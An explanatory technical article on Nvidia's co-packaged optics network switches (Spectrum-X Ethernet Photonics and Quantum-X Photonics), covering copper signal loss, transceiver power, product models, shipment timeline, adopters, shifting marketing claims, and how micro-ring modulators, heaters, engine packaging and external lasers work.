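# Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics switches and the move to co-packaged optics

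## How data leaves a switch, and why the optics use so much power

In a network switch with co-packaged optics (CPO), the parts that convert electrical signals to light sit in the same package as the switch chip. In most data centers today, those parts sit in pluggable transceivers, which are replaceable modules that slide into the front panel of the switch. Nvidia, the leading maker of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models, sells two families of co-packaged switches. Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics is for Ethernet networks, and Quantum-X Photonics is for InfiniBand, a networking standard with roots in supercomputing. The argument for both starts with power consumption, because a pluggable transceiver uses a large part of its power to repair a signal that a short stretch of copper has damaged.

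### The path between two GPUs

The largest AI models do not fit in the memory of one GPU, so operators split each model across many GPUs, which exchange data throughout the work. To send data to a GPU in another rack, a GPU first passes it to a network card, which groups the bits into packets and adds an address to each. Inside a chip, data moves over many slow parallel wires; *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) describes hundreds of connections running at about 4 Gb/s each. Bringing all those wires out of the chip would take far too much room, so a circuit at its edge, the SerDes (serializer/deserializer), combines their data into a few fast lanes. In current equipment, each lane carries 200 Gb/s, and four lanes make an 800 Gb/s port.

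Each lane's signal leaves the chip as a rapidly changing voltage on copper. The copper runs 15 to 30 cm to the front panel, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). In the transceiver at the front panel, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the signal, a driver amplifies it, and a modulator imprints it on laser light as changes in brightness. At the other end of the fiber, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens the current, and a second DSP cleans up the result. More copper carries the signal to the switch chip, whose SerDes spreads it back out over slow parallel wires. The chip reads the address and picks an exit port, and the sequence begins again.

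Most trips involve several switches. Semiconductor Engineering's *Linear Pluggable Optics Save Energy In Data Centers* describes the leaf-and-spine layout common in data centers, in which leaf switches connect to the servers and spine switches connect the leaves to one another. The bit goes from the first GPU's network card to a leaf, then to a spine, a second leaf, and the second GPU's card. If every hop is optical, it crosses four fibers and passes through eight transceivers. Some operators put a leaf switch at the top of each rack and connect it to the servers with copper, which removes four of the eight transceivers.

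### Scale-up, scale-out and layers of switches

The network that joins racks in this way is called the scale-out network. A separate and much faster scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connects the GPUs within a rack, or a small group of racks, closely enough for them to share memory. Liu, Tracy and colleagues (2025) describe this division in *Next Generation CEI-448G Framework*, written for the OIF (Optical Internetworking Forum), an industry body that writes specifications for such links. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the photonics company Lightmatter, gives typical delays.

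| | Scale-up | Scale-out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs or similar chips joined | about 100 | over 100,000 | Liu and colleagues |
| Physical extent | one rack | a whole data center | Liu and colleagues |
| Data rate per GPU, each way (Nvidia GB300) | 7.2 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s | Patel and colleagues |
| Delay | 100–250 nanoseconds | 2–10 microseconds | Bernadskiy and colleagues |
| Usual medium | copper | optical fiber | Liu and colleagues |

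Copper suits the scale-up network because it is cheap, fast and uses little power over a meter or two. Bernadskiy and colleagues note that Huawei's CloudMatrix system instead joins 384 AI chips in one scale-up network with pluggable optics, consuming more power in order to connect more chips.

The number of ports on a switch limits how many GPUs a scale-out network can join. One switch with *k* ports can join *k* GPUs. To join more, builders add a second layer of switches, called spines, above the first layer, called leaves. Each leaf uses half its ports for GPUs and half for spines, so it can send as much data up to the spines as it receives from its GPUs. A spine with *k* ports can connect *k* leaves, and each leaf serves *k*/2 GPUs, so two layers can join *k*²/2 GPUs. Patel and colleagues give the limit for *L* layers as 2(*k*/2)^*L*. With 128-port switches, two layers can join 8,192 GPUs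 and three can join 524,288. With 512-port switches, two layers can join 131,072.

Each layer of the network adds more optics. In an all-optical network of two layers, each GPU accounts for four optical ports: one on its network card, two on a leaf switch (one facing down and one facing up) and one on a spine switch. A third layer adds two more. For a two-layer cluster of 18,432 GPUs, Patel and colleagues count 18,432 modules of 800 Gb/s in the network cards and 27,648 modules of 1.6 Tb/s in the switches. Each switch module serves two ports, so their count matches the three switch ports per GPU. Nvidia points out that the number of transceivers grows faster than the number of GPUs, and the extra layers are the reason.

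### Why copper weakens a fast signal

Engineers state the loss on a link in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. The loss in dB is 10 × log₁₀(power in ÷ power out). A loss of 3 dB halves the power of a signal, 10 dB leaves a tenth of it and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. Losses along a path add up, so two stretches that each lose 3 dB lose 6 dB in total and leave a quarter of the power.

Each centimeter of a copper trace on a circuit board removes the same fraction of the signal power that reaches it. The loss in decibels is therefore proportional to the trace's length. If a signal loses 5 dB over 10 cm of a trace, it loses 10 dB over 20 cm.

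Loss also rises with signaling speed, for two main reasons. A rapidly alternating current flows mostly in a thin layer at the conductor's surface, which raises the resistance. The insulating board material around the trace also absorbs a little energy each time the electric field reverses, and a faster signal reverses it more often. Reflections from connectors and leakage between neighboring traces also become harder to control at higher speeds. The OIF's targets for copper cable reach, which Liu and colleagues list, have therefore fallen from 3 m at 56 Gb/s per lane to 2 m at 112 Gb/s and 1 m at 224 Gb/s.

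The industry has slowed this decline by changing how a lane encodes data. The older method uses two voltage levels, one for 0 and one for 1. PAM4 (pulse amplitude modulation with four levels) uses four, which stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, so each symbol carries two bits. A 200 Gb/s lane runs at up to 224 Gb/s including coding overhead. At that rate, PAM4 sends 112 billion symbols a second instead of 224 billion, so the copper has to carry frequencies up to about 56 GHz instead of 112 GHz. The drawback is that, within the same overall voltage swing, the gaps between neighboring levels are only a third as wide, so less noise is needed for one level to be misread as the next.

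Even with PAM4, a signal at 200 Gb/s per lane loses 22 dB between the chip and the pluggable module, according to Kohli and Teissier, leaving about 0.6% of its original power. Single-mode fiber loses less than 0.3 dB per kilometer, so the copper inside the box weakens the signal as much as 70 km of fiber would. Nvidia also gives 22 dB for pluggable optics, compared with 4 dB for its co-packaged switches.

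### What the DSP repairs

Copper weakens fast changes in a signal more than slow ones, which distorts the signal's shape, so amplification alone can't restore it. A sharp step in voltage arrives as a slope, and each symbol smears into the ones that follow. At 112 billion symbols a second, each symbol lasts about 9 trillionths of a second, so even a little smearing can make the receiver misread a voltage level.

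The DSP reverses this damage in stages. In a typical design, a converter turns the incoming voltage into a stream of numbers. Digital filters then estimate how much of each symbol has spilled into its neighbors and subtract it, a step known as equalization. The DSP also recovers the original timing from the incoming signal and sends the symbols on at even intervals. This step, called retiming, stops small timing errors from accumulating along the path.

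Error correction deals with the errors that remain. The sender adds redundant bits calculated from the data, and the receiver uses them to find and fix mistakes. The OIF's 224 Gb/s electrical specification, as Liu and colleagues describe it, allows one wrong bit in 10,000 before correction and targets no more than one in a million billion afterward. At those limits, an 800 Gb/s port would have 80 million errors a second before correction and one every 21 minutes after it. In many links the chips at the two ends handle the correction, while in others the DSPs in the modules add a further code to protect the optical stretch.

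All of this processing uses power because the DSP must do it for every symbol, on every lane, in both directions. A four-lane 800 Gb/s module handles roughly 450 billion symbols a second each way. The other main parts, such as the laser, the modulator driver and the receiving amplifier, do no comparable calculation.

According to Semiconductor Engineering, the DSP uses roughly half of the module's power, and Patel and colleagues give nearly the same share for one type of 800 Gb/s module. For another type, they budget 6 to 7 W for the DSP out of a total of 16 to 17 W, or about 40%. Half is therefore a fair rule of thumb, though probably a little high for some modules.

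### Energy per bit

Ports run at different speeds, so engineers compare their power use by dividing watts by bits per second. A watt is one joule per second, so the result is in joules per bit. A module that draws 16 W at 800 Gb/s uses 16 ÷ 800,000,000,000 joules for each bit, or 20 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). *Linear Pluggable Optics* (Ramachandra and Rezaie, 2026) reports that the first 1.6 Tb/s modules need more than 30 W, which is more than 18.75 pJ per bit. The data rate doubled but the energy per bit hardly fell, so the front panel had to shed nearly twice as much heat from each module.

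Published figures for the energy use of conventional modules vary. Kohli and Teissier give about 10 pJ per bit, and Bernadskiy and colleagues give 16. OIF members who spoke to Semiconductor Engineering cited 18, a number from Andy Bechtolsheim of the switch maker Arista. The figures probably differ partly because they cover different types and generations of module. They may also differ in whether they include the SerDes in the switch chip, which uses about 3.5 pJ per bit according to Kohli and Teissier and 5 according to Bernadskiy and colleagues.

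In Kohli and Teissier's breakdown of the SerDes, merging the slow wires into a fast lane uses about 0.25 pJ per bit, and converting to PAM4 uses about the same. Compensating for signal loss in the copper takes from 0.5 pJ to more than 4 pJ per bit, depending on how much is lost.

OIF's *Energy Efficient Interfaces Framework* (2026) requires 5 to 10 pJ per bit for scale-out links of up to at least 300 m, and less than 5 pJ per bit for scale-up links. Most of the figures above for conventional modules are far higher than the scale-out requirement allows.

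The energy also adds up along the route. A module's power covers sending and receiving at the same time, so at 20 pJ per bit, the two modules on a busy fiber together use 20 pJ for each bit that crosses it. Sending a bit over the four fibers between two GPUs therefore takes about 80 pJ in the transceivers alone.

Patel and colleagues estimate that DSPs use up to 480 kW in the scale-out network of an 18,432-GPU cluster, or about 1.8 kW for each rack of servers. For 200,000 GPUs on a three-layer network, they estimate that all the transceivers together use 17 MW, or about 85 W per GPU. That is about 4% of the full cluster's 435 MW, far less than the GPUs and the servers around them use.

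### Five places to put the optics

The main optical formats differ in how far the electrical signal travels before it becomes light and how much retiming it gets on the way. They are listed below from the longest copper path to the shortest, with the upper limits that Liu and colleagues give for each distance.

- Fully retimed pluggable transceivers sit at the front panel, up to about 250 mm from the switch chip, and their DSPs retime the signal in both directions.
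- Transmit-retimed optics fit the same front panel but retime the signal only on its way out to the fiber, an arrangement for which OIF has a specification at 112 Gb/s per lane.
- Linear pluggable optics (LPO) also plug into the front panel but contain no DSP, which leaves most of the repair work to the SerDes in the switch chip.
- Near-packaged optics (NPO) move the optical engine, the small assembly of photonic and electronic chips that does the conversion, to a separate substrate within about 150 mm of the switch chip, where the shorter copper path can make a retiming chip unnecessary.
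- Co-packaged optics mount the optical engine in the switch chip's own package, within about 50 mm, so the signal reaches it with little damage to repair.

A short path makes it possible to drop the DSP, but Priyank Shukla of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that co-packaged optics can still use retiming. Nvidia's co-packaged switches leave out the retiming DSP.

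## What Nvidia announced and what it has shipped

Nvidia began shipping its Ethernet switches with co-packaged optics to selected partners in the summer of 2026, about 16 months after it first showed them. In August it announced that they were in full production. Three of its product names are easy to confuse. Spectrum-6 is a switch chip. Spectrum-X is the wider Ethernet platform, which combines switches with Nvidia's network cards and software. Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics refers to the Spectrum-X switches that have co-packaged optics. Nvidia also sells the Spectrum-6 chip in switches that take pluggable transceivers, so a customer that buys the chip may not be buying co-packaged optics.

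### From the first showing to December 2026

Nvidia presented both of its co-packaged switch families, Ethernet and InfiniBand, at its GTC conference on 18 March 2025. It expected the InfiniBand switches to be available later that year and the Ethernet switches in 2026. In a later blog post, Nvidia moved the InfiniBand date to early 2026 and narrowed the Ethernet date to the second half of that year.

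On 5 January 2026, at CES, Nvidia launched Rubin, a platform of six chips that includes a new GPU, a processor called Vera and the Spectrum-6 switch chip. The main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia presented the photonics switches as part of the network that would connect these racks. It said Rubin was already in "full production", although partners would not have Rubin-based products to sell until the second half of the year.

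Nvidia's next announcement, on 16 March 2026, added a rack for the switches, called the Spectrum-6 SPX Ethernet rack, but buyers can fill it with either Spectrum-X Ethernet or Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches. Nvidia also announced that seven chips, including Spectrum-6, were in full production, though this referred to the chip and not the finished switch with its optics.

By early June the photonics switches were in production, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. In July the market research firm TrendForce reported that Nvidia had started shipping them to selected partners. Telecompaper's summary of the report, *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, also says that the rival chipmaker Broadcom was continuing limited shipments of its own co-packaged switch, the 51.2 Tb/s Bailly.

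On 14 August, Deep News' *AI Data Centers Enter the Silicon Photonics Era* reported that the Ethernet switches had reached full production. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reports that Nvidia also named the five companies that make the switch and its parts.

Nvidia used "full production" for the Rubin platform in January, for the chips in March and for the optical switches in August. For Rubin, the phrase came many months before the main product reached customers. In August, StorageReview still expected production shipments of Vera Rubin to begin in the fall, and Nvidia reported in its results of 17 November that the NVL72 "has shipped". The August announcement is good evidence that the factories were making optical switches, but weaker evidence of how many had reached customers.

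The largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor needed, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. This doesn't indicate how many photonics switches are in use, because operators can also connect the racks with InfiniBand or with Ethernet switches that have pluggable optics.

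In late November, Nvidia still described the Ethernet switches on its product page as in full production. The large working installation it presents there belongs to the GPU rental company Lambda and uses the InfiniBand model. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) describes switches with 144 ports, which matches the InfiniBand model but neither of the Ethernet models. Nvidia does not say in any of these announcements how many Ethernet photonics switches it has shipped, or name a data center where they carry production traffic.

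### The models

Nvidia's hardware manual covers four switches based on Spectrum-6, two with co-packaged optics and two that take pluggable transceivers. Heights are in rack units (U), where 1U is about 44 mm.

| Model | Optics | Spectrum-6 chips | Total bandwidth | Ports | Height | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN6810-LD | co-packaged | 1 | 102.4 Tb/s | 128 × 800 Gb/s | 2U | liquid |
| SN6800-LD | co-packaged | 4 | 409.6 Tb/s | 512 × 800 Gb/s or 2,048 × 200 Gb/s | 5U | liquid |
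| SN6600-LD | pluggable | 1 | 102.4 Tb/s | 128 × 800 Gb/s | 2U | liquid |
| SN6600 | pluggable | 1 | 102.4 Tb/s | 128 × 800 Gb/s | 3U | air |

The closest comparison between co-packaged and pluggable optics is between the SN6810-LD, which is a photonics switch, and the SN6600-LD, which uses pluggable modules. Nvidia lists the same chip, bandwidth, height, type of cooling and power supply for both, and their weights differ by half a kilogram. The SN6600-LD has 64 sockets, each for a module that serves two 800 Gb/s ports, so Nvidia's claim that each photonics switch replaces 64 transceivers fits the SN6810-LD. By the same count, the four-chip SN6800-LD would replace 256.

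Both photonics models need liquid cooling and take their power from a busbar, a metal conductor that runs along the rack and supplies direct current at about 48 V. For an operator whose switch racks have only air cooling, the only option in this product range is the SN6600, which uses pluggable transceivers.

In a January 2026 blog post, Nvidia offered the SN6800-LD with 512 ports of 800 Gb/s or 2,048 ports of 200 Gb/s, but the switch's manual lists no speed above 200 Gb/s. The internal wiring may explain the difference. Each of the switch's 512 main fiber connectors can carry four 200 Gb/s lanes, and fibers inside the box distribute the lanes among the switch's four chips. If a connector's four lanes go to four different chips, they can't form a single 800 Gb/s port.

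A two-layer network can connect more GPUs if each network card splits its 800 Gb/s connection into four 200 Gb/s links and connects each link to a separate parallel network, or plane. Each Spectrum-6 chip can then serve as a switch with 512 ports instead of 128, which raises the limit sixteenfold, to 131,072 GPUs, each connected to all four planes. Nvidia claims that its multiplane designs reduce the number of switches a data center needs by a factor of 1.7.

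The InfiniBand model, the Quantum-X Q3450-LD, belongs to a different product line. It is liquid-cooled and has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s, totaling 115 Tb/s. *Spectrum X Photonics*, a reference page on both families, gives its height as 4U and dates Lambda's production use of it to June 2026. Nvidia says the switch can connect over 10,000 GPUs in two layers. This agrees with the *k*²/2 formula, which gives 10,368 for a 144-port switch. The Q3450-LD runs its lanes at 200 Gb/s, like the Ethernet photonics models, but uses a different switch chip and network protocol, so a result from a Quantum-X cluster is only indirect evidence about Spectrum-X.

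### Who has agreed to use them

Nvidia named the first customers for the Spectrum-6 chip in July. *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026) covered the announcement on 23 July. StorageReview listed early adopters of the photonics switches in August, and Nvidia's product page listed first adopters in late November.

| Company | Spectrum-6 chip (July) | Photonics switches (August) | Photonics switches (November) |
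|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes |
| Oracle | yes | yes | yes |
| Nebius | yes | yes | – |
| Lambda | – | yes | yes |
| IBM Cloud | – | yes | – |
| Meta | – | – | yes |
| SpaceXAI | yes | – | – |
| Tesla | yes | – | – |

A dash means only that the company is missing from that list, so Nebius and IBM Cloud, for example, may still be customers. None of the lists includes order sizes or delivery dates.

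CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has been a little more specific than most. Its director of product for networking, Min Jun, said in July that the company was bringing Spectrum-6 and "liquid-cooled Spectrum-X Ethernet infrastructure" into its data centers. That description fits both the SN6810-LD and the SN6600-LD, which uses pluggable transceivers. Laurelle Roseman, a vice president at Nebius, said her company had brought Spectrum-6 in early, but she too meant the chip, not its optics. Microsoft and Oracle appear on all three lists, and Nvidia expects both to be among the first to offer Vera Rubin systems connected by Spectrum-6.

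Meta has given the most detail about its hardware. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe IceCube, a liquid-cooled switch with 128 ports of 800 Gb/s. Meta has one version with Nvidia's Spectrum-6 and another with Broadcom's Tomahawk6C, and runs its own operating system on both. It will use Spectrum-6 in the network that connects its Vera Rubin systems, according to Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*. Choosing Spectrum-6 does not commit Meta to the photonics switches, and the evidence that it will adopt them is its inclusion on Nvidia's November list.

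Lambda is the only company in the table already running a large network with co-packaged optics, though it uses InfiniBand rather than Ethernet. Public information about the others is mostly limited to their names on a list.

### How the claims have changed

Nvidia has revised the numbers and wording of its claims since March 2025. The first claims applied to the Ethernet and InfiniBand families together, as do the general figures on its product page. The other rows in the table below concern Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics.

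| Date and source | Power | Reliability | Uptime | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2025, Nvidia | "3.5x more power efficiency" | "10x better network resiliency at scale" | – | "traditional methods" |
| 5 January 2026, Nvidia | "5x better power efficiency" | "10x greater reliability" | "5x longer uptime for AI applications" | "traditional methods" |
| January 2026 blog, Nvidia | "5x power reduction per 1.6 Tb/s port" | "10x greater network resiliency" | "5x longer link flap-free AI uptime" | power: "pluggable interconnects"; uptime: "off-the-shelf Ethernet solutions"; resiliency: none stated |
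| 16 March 2026, Nvidia | "up to 5x greater optical power efficiency" | "10x higher resiliency" | – | "traditional pluggable transceivers" |
| July 2026, Nvidia | "5x higher power efficiency" | "10x improved mean time between incidents" | – | none stated |
| Late November 2026, Nvidia | "5x better power efficiency" | "15x higher network reliability" | "longer sustained application runtimes", with no number | pluggable transceivers |

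The power figure was still 3.5x in Nvidia's slides for the 2025 Hot Chips conference. It rose to 5x at the Rubin launch, and Nvidia did not explain the increase in either of its January texts. The January blog post has the clearest unit, a 1.6 Tb/s port, which equals two of the 800 Gb/s ports in the model table. In March Nvidia limited the claim to "optical" power efficiency and added "up to". Its product page uses the broader phrase "network power efficiency" for the same 5x, although the wattages there are again for a single port. A fivefold saving on a port's optics is a much smaller saving as a share of the whole switch's power, because the switch chip also uses power.

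Nvidia's reliability claims cover several different ideas. Reliability usually means how seldom something fails, while resiliency means how well a network keeps working when something does. Mean time between incidents depends on which events count as incidents. StorageReview interprets an incident as anything in the optical path that takes a link down, whereas Deep News reported the August claim as a tenfold increase in mean time between failures. Incidents in this sense differ from failures because a link can drop out and recover without any part having failed.

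On its product page, Nvidia applies the 15x figure to its co-packaged switches in general, but still gives 10x for mean time between incidents on the Ethernet switches. The two figures may describe different hardware or different kinds of event, so the 15x is not clearly an update of the earlier 10x.

The uptime claim makes more sense as worded in the January blog post, which refers to "link flap-free" uptime. A link flap is a brief loss and recovery of a connection, which can stall a training job, and "link flap-free" uptime is the length of time a job runs before the next flap. That interval could become five times longer, whereas the total hours a network is available could not if it already works 99% of the time.

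Ashkan Seyedi, Nvidia's director of product marketing, wrote the blog post, according to Design & Reuse's *NVIDIA Includes Ethernet Photonics in New Six-Chip AI Rubin Platform* (2026). Seyedi uses pluggable interconnects as the baseline for power but off-the-shelf Ethernet as the baseline for uptime. Only the power comparison is directly about optics. Nvidia's Ethernet platform also differs from off-the-shelf equipment in its network cards and software, and Nvidia advertises the platform's ability to route traffic quickly around failures. Some of the fivefold gain in uptime could therefore come from features that a Spectrum-X switch with pluggable transceivers also has. Deep News reported the same uptime claim in August with conventional pluggable optics as the baseline, which would make it a claim about the optics alone.

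## How the optics inside the switch work

In a Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics switch, each outgoing signal travels about a centimeter over copper before an optical engine turns it into light, and fibers carry the light to the front panel. The short path avoids most of the electrical loss, but it puts heat-sensitive optical parts next to a very hot chip.

### From the switch chip to the fiber

Patel and colleagues describe the Spectrum-6 package as a large switch die surrounded by eight smaller dies, or chiplets, two on each side. Each chiplet holds the SerDes circuits for 64 lanes. Putting these circuits on chiplets leaves the central die free for switching and provides more die edge for the lanes' connections.

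Outgoing data takes this route:

1. The switch die passes the data to one of the SerDes chiplets.
2. The chiplet combines it into a 200 Gb/s lane and sends the signal across the package to an optical engine.
3. A driver in the engine's electronic chip amplifies the signal and applies it as a voltage to a micro-ring modulator, a tiny loop of silicon on the photonic chip.
4. The modulator varies the brightness of steady light from a laser outside the package.
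5. A grating on the photonic chip turns the light out through the chip's surface, where a small lens focuses it into a fiber.

Incoming light arrives on a separate fiber. A photodetector on the photonic chip converts it to an electrical signal, an amplifier on the electronic chip strengthens that signal, and the SerDes chiplet recovers the data for the switch die.

Each optical engine handles 16 lanes in each direction at 200 Gb/s per lane, for 3.2 Tb/s per engine and 102.4 Tb/s across 32 engines. The electrical side matches this total with 512 lanes, 64 on each of eight chiplets. Each chiplet serves four engines.

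Nvidia counts 32 engines in the package, but Patel and colleagues report 36, including four spares in case an engine fails. Spares may be easier to use in the factory than in a data center, because each engine has its own fibers, and once these are in place, a failed engine's fibers do not connect to the spare.

All these parts need a package with a base of 110 by 110 mm, more than twice the area of the package for Nvidia's Blackwell GPU.

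### What "63x better signal integrity" means

With pluggable transceivers, the electrical signal travels 14 to 16 inches (36 to 41 cm), according to Nvidia's *A New Era in Data Center Networking*. Patel and colleagues' estimate is shorter. With co-packaged optics, the signal travels less than half an inch. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* reports that the shorter path cuts the electrical loss from up to 22 dB to about 4 dB.

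The difference in signal loss is 18 dB, which is a factor of 63 in power (10^(18/10) ≈ 63). Nvidia describes this on its product page as "63x better signal integrity". About 40% of the signal's power reaches the optics in the co-packaged switch, compared with 0.6% on the longer path. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, two signals that start with the same power differ in voltage at the optics by a factor of only about eight.

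The ratio compares only signal loss, so it does not mean that the switch makes 63 times fewer errors or uses 63 times less energy. Signal integrity also depends on reflections, noise and timing errors, which a loss figure does not measure. Nvidia's 22 dB is an upper limit, so the improvement is smaller for ports with shorter copper paths.

The figure also leaves out the optical part of the link, where co-packaged and pluggable optics both lose light. Patel and colleagues put the loss in a micro-ring modulator at 3 to 5 dB. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane*, give another 4 to 6 dB for the connectors and fiber in links of 100 m to 2 km. They also note that the modulator and photodetector limit the signal at 200 Gb/s, so some electronic correction is still necessary. In a switch with no DSP in its optics, the SerDes presumably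 does this correction.

### How a micro-ring modulates light

A micro-ring modulator is a loop of silicon next to a straight waveguide, a silicon channel that guides light much as a fiber does. The gap between them is narrow enough for some light to cross into the loop. If a whole number of wavelengths fits around the loop, light that has gone around once is in step with the light entering, and it builds up, an effect called resonance. Light leaking back into the waveguide then cancels much of the light there, so the output dims. At other wavelengths, nearly all the light stays in the waveguide and passes the loop.

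The engine sends data by shifting the resonance slightly. A voltage pulls mobile electric charges out of part of the ring, which raises the silicon's refractive index and moves the resonance to a longer wavelength. The laser's wavelength stays fixed, close enough to the resonance that a small shift changes how much light gets past. To send PAM4, the ring uses four voltage levels, which produce four levels of brightness.

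Huang and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Labs and Texas A&M University describe their own ring, which has a radius of 12 micrometers and runs at 200 Gb/s. Changing the voltage by 1.6 V shifts the ring's resonance by 44 picometers (trillionths of a meter), about an eighth of the resonance's width. Nvidia's rings work on the same principle at the same speed, though their dimensions may differ.

A ring that holds light for longer responds more strongly to a given voltage, but more slowly. In the Hewlett Packard ring, the stored light falls to about a third of its initial level in 2.6 trillionths of a second. At this data rate, a symbol lasts about 10 trillionths of a second. If the ring held light that long, light from one symbol would interfere with the next, according to ytyuted in *EP39. 突破 200Gbps 傳輸極限*, a Chinese-language article about a paper Nvidia presented at the 2026 OFC optics conference.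 Designers therefore let the light escape sooner and accept a weaker response. They can gain more speed by setting the laser about twice as far from the resonance as the point where brightness changes most steeply, but this reduces the contrast between the levels somewhat.

The main alternative is the Mach-Zehnder modulator, which Broadcom uses in its Bailly switch. It splits the light between two arms, uses a voltage to change the timing between them, and recombines the light so the halves reinforce or cancel each other. Light passes through each arm only once, so the arms must be long. Patel and colleagues give an area of about 12,000 square micrometers for a Mach-Zehnder modulator and 25 to 225 for a micro-ring. They add that the difference matters less once the drivers and control circuits are included, since both types need them.

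Switching a micro-ring takes less than 0.1 pJ per bit, according to Huang and colleagues, compared with roughly 10 to 20 pJ per bit for a whole pluggable transceiver. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the first covers only the energy to move charge in and out of the ring and excludes the driver, the laser and the ring's heater.

### Keeping the rings at the right temperature

Heat also raises silicon's refractive index. Each degree Celsius shifts a ring's resonance by about 80 picometers, so half a degree shifts it about as far as the full voltage swing does in the Hewlett Packard ring. Patel and colleagues write that a micro-ring's performance collapses after a shift of about 100 picometers, which takes little more than one degree. They estimate that micro-rings are 10 to 100 times more sensitive to temperature than other modulators.

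An OIF specification for co-packaged optics allows engine case temperatures from 15 to 85°C. Over that range, the resonance would move by 5,600 picometers, about 16 times its own width. Each ring therefore has a tiny heater, which a control circuit adjusts to keep the resonance in the right place relative to the laser. The heater can't cool the ring, so the circuit has to keep the ring warmer than its surroundings and turn the heater down when the package warms up.

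The laser light also heats the ring, which can stabilize or destabilize it. As ytyuted explains, designers set the laser to a slightly shorter wavelength than the resonance. If the ring warms, its resonance moves away from the laser's wavelength, so less light enters and the ring cools. If the laser were set to a slightly longer wavelength than the resonance, warming would bring the two closer, let in more light and heat the ring further.

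Liquid cooling reduces how much the heaters have to correct. In Nvidia's Quantum-X switch, copper cold plates carry heat away from the switch chips and help keep the neighboring optics at a stable temperature. Both Spectrum-X photonics models are also liquid-cooled, and Nvidia rates them for surrounding air temperatures of 5 to 40°C.

Ayar Labs, a company that makes optical engines, has tested how quickly this kind of control can react. It varied the laser's wavelength to simulate temperature changes, rather than heating the rings themselves. Patel and colleagues report that the link had no bit errors at rates equivalent to up to 800°C per second. This is encouraging for micro-rings in general, but the test used different hardware from Nvidia's and did not include a hot switch chip.

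### Two chips in one engine

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the engine's electronic and photonic chips and joins them in a process called COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine). The electronic chip contains the drivers, receiving amplifiers and heater controls, and the photonic chip contains the waveguides, micro-rings and photodetectors.

The two chips benefit from different manufacturing processes. Smaller transistors make the electronics faster and more efficient, but optical parts gain little from shrinking and often work better at larger sizes. For the Quantum-X engine, Patel and colleagues report that TSMC uses a 6-nanometer process for the electronic chip and an older 65-nanometer process for the photonic one. Some manufacturers can make both kinds of circuit on a single chip, but not with transistors as small as those in the electronic chip.

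TSMC stacks the electronic chip on the photonic chip and bonds their copper contacts directly, without solder bumps. Bumps and wires store small amounts of energy, which distorts a fast signal. At around 100 GHz, a connection has to be shorter than about 250 micrometers to avoid strong reflections, according to ytyuted, and direct bonding keeps it far below that. The short connection also helps the control circuit react quickly when a ring's temperature changes. Patel and colleagues reproduce TSMC's own comparison, in which engines bonded this way have more than 23 times the bandwidth density of engines joined with bumps, at the same power.

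Light enters and leaves through gratings on the face of the photonic chip. The face has room for several rows of fibers, compared with only one along an edge, and the manufacturer can test the optics before cutting the wafer into chips. But gratings usually lose more light than edge connections and work over a narrower range of wavelengths.

The narrow range matters less for the current switches, which send one 200 Gb/s lane over each fiber. Nvidia has also been working on engines that combine several wavelengths in one fiber. At the ISSCC chip conference, it presented a design with eight wavelengths carrying 32 Gb/s each and a ninth carrying a timing signal (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, *ISSCC 2026*, 2026). Ahmad, Wong and Nishball expect Nvidia to use this approach in scale-up networks, so results for that design do not apply to Spectrum-X switches.

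### The lasers and the fiber connector

The lasers are in external modules that plug into the front panel. This keeps them away from the heat of the switch chip, which would make them fail sooner, and makes them easier to replace. Each module contains eight lasers and supplies 32 outgoing lanes, so each laser serves four.

The SN6810-LD has 512 lanes and needs 128 lasers, one for every four lanes, in 16 modules. *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, which Shainer (2025) presented for Nvidia at the Hot Chips conference, compares co-packaged optics with a pluggable transceiver that has one laser per lane, or eight for 1.6 Tb/s. The 64 such transceivers that the switch replaces would contain 512 lasers.

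Nvidia says its design also cuts the number of lasers in the whole data center by a factor of four, but this is true only if every optical port uses co-packaged optics. In a two-layer, all-optical network, each GPU needs four ports, one on its network card and three on switches. With pluggable transceivers, these ports use 16 lasers. If only the switches move to co-packaged optics, the switch ports need three lasers and the network card still needs four, so the total falls to seven, a reduction by a factor of about 2.3.

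Each external laser must also be more powerful. Dividing its light among four lanes leaves each lane with a quarter of the power, a loss of 6 dB, and the connectors and modulators add further losses. In an example from Patel and colleagues, each laser must supply 24.5 dBm, about 280 milliwatts. They add that powerful lasers produce more heat and age faster when they run hot.

The manufacturer tests each optical engine and solders only the working ones to the base of the package. Machines attach the fibers last, through a detachable connector, so the fibers don't go through soldering. Testing the engines beforehand can't reveal damage caused by soldering, so Nvidia's claim of "guaranteed 100% yield" for this method can apply only to the engines before they are soldered, not to the finished packages.

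The Quantum-X InfiniBand switch uses an earlier engine with half as many lanes. Its engines sit in groups of three on small assemblies that plug into sockets. Patel and colleagues note that a strict definition might class them as near-packaged optics.

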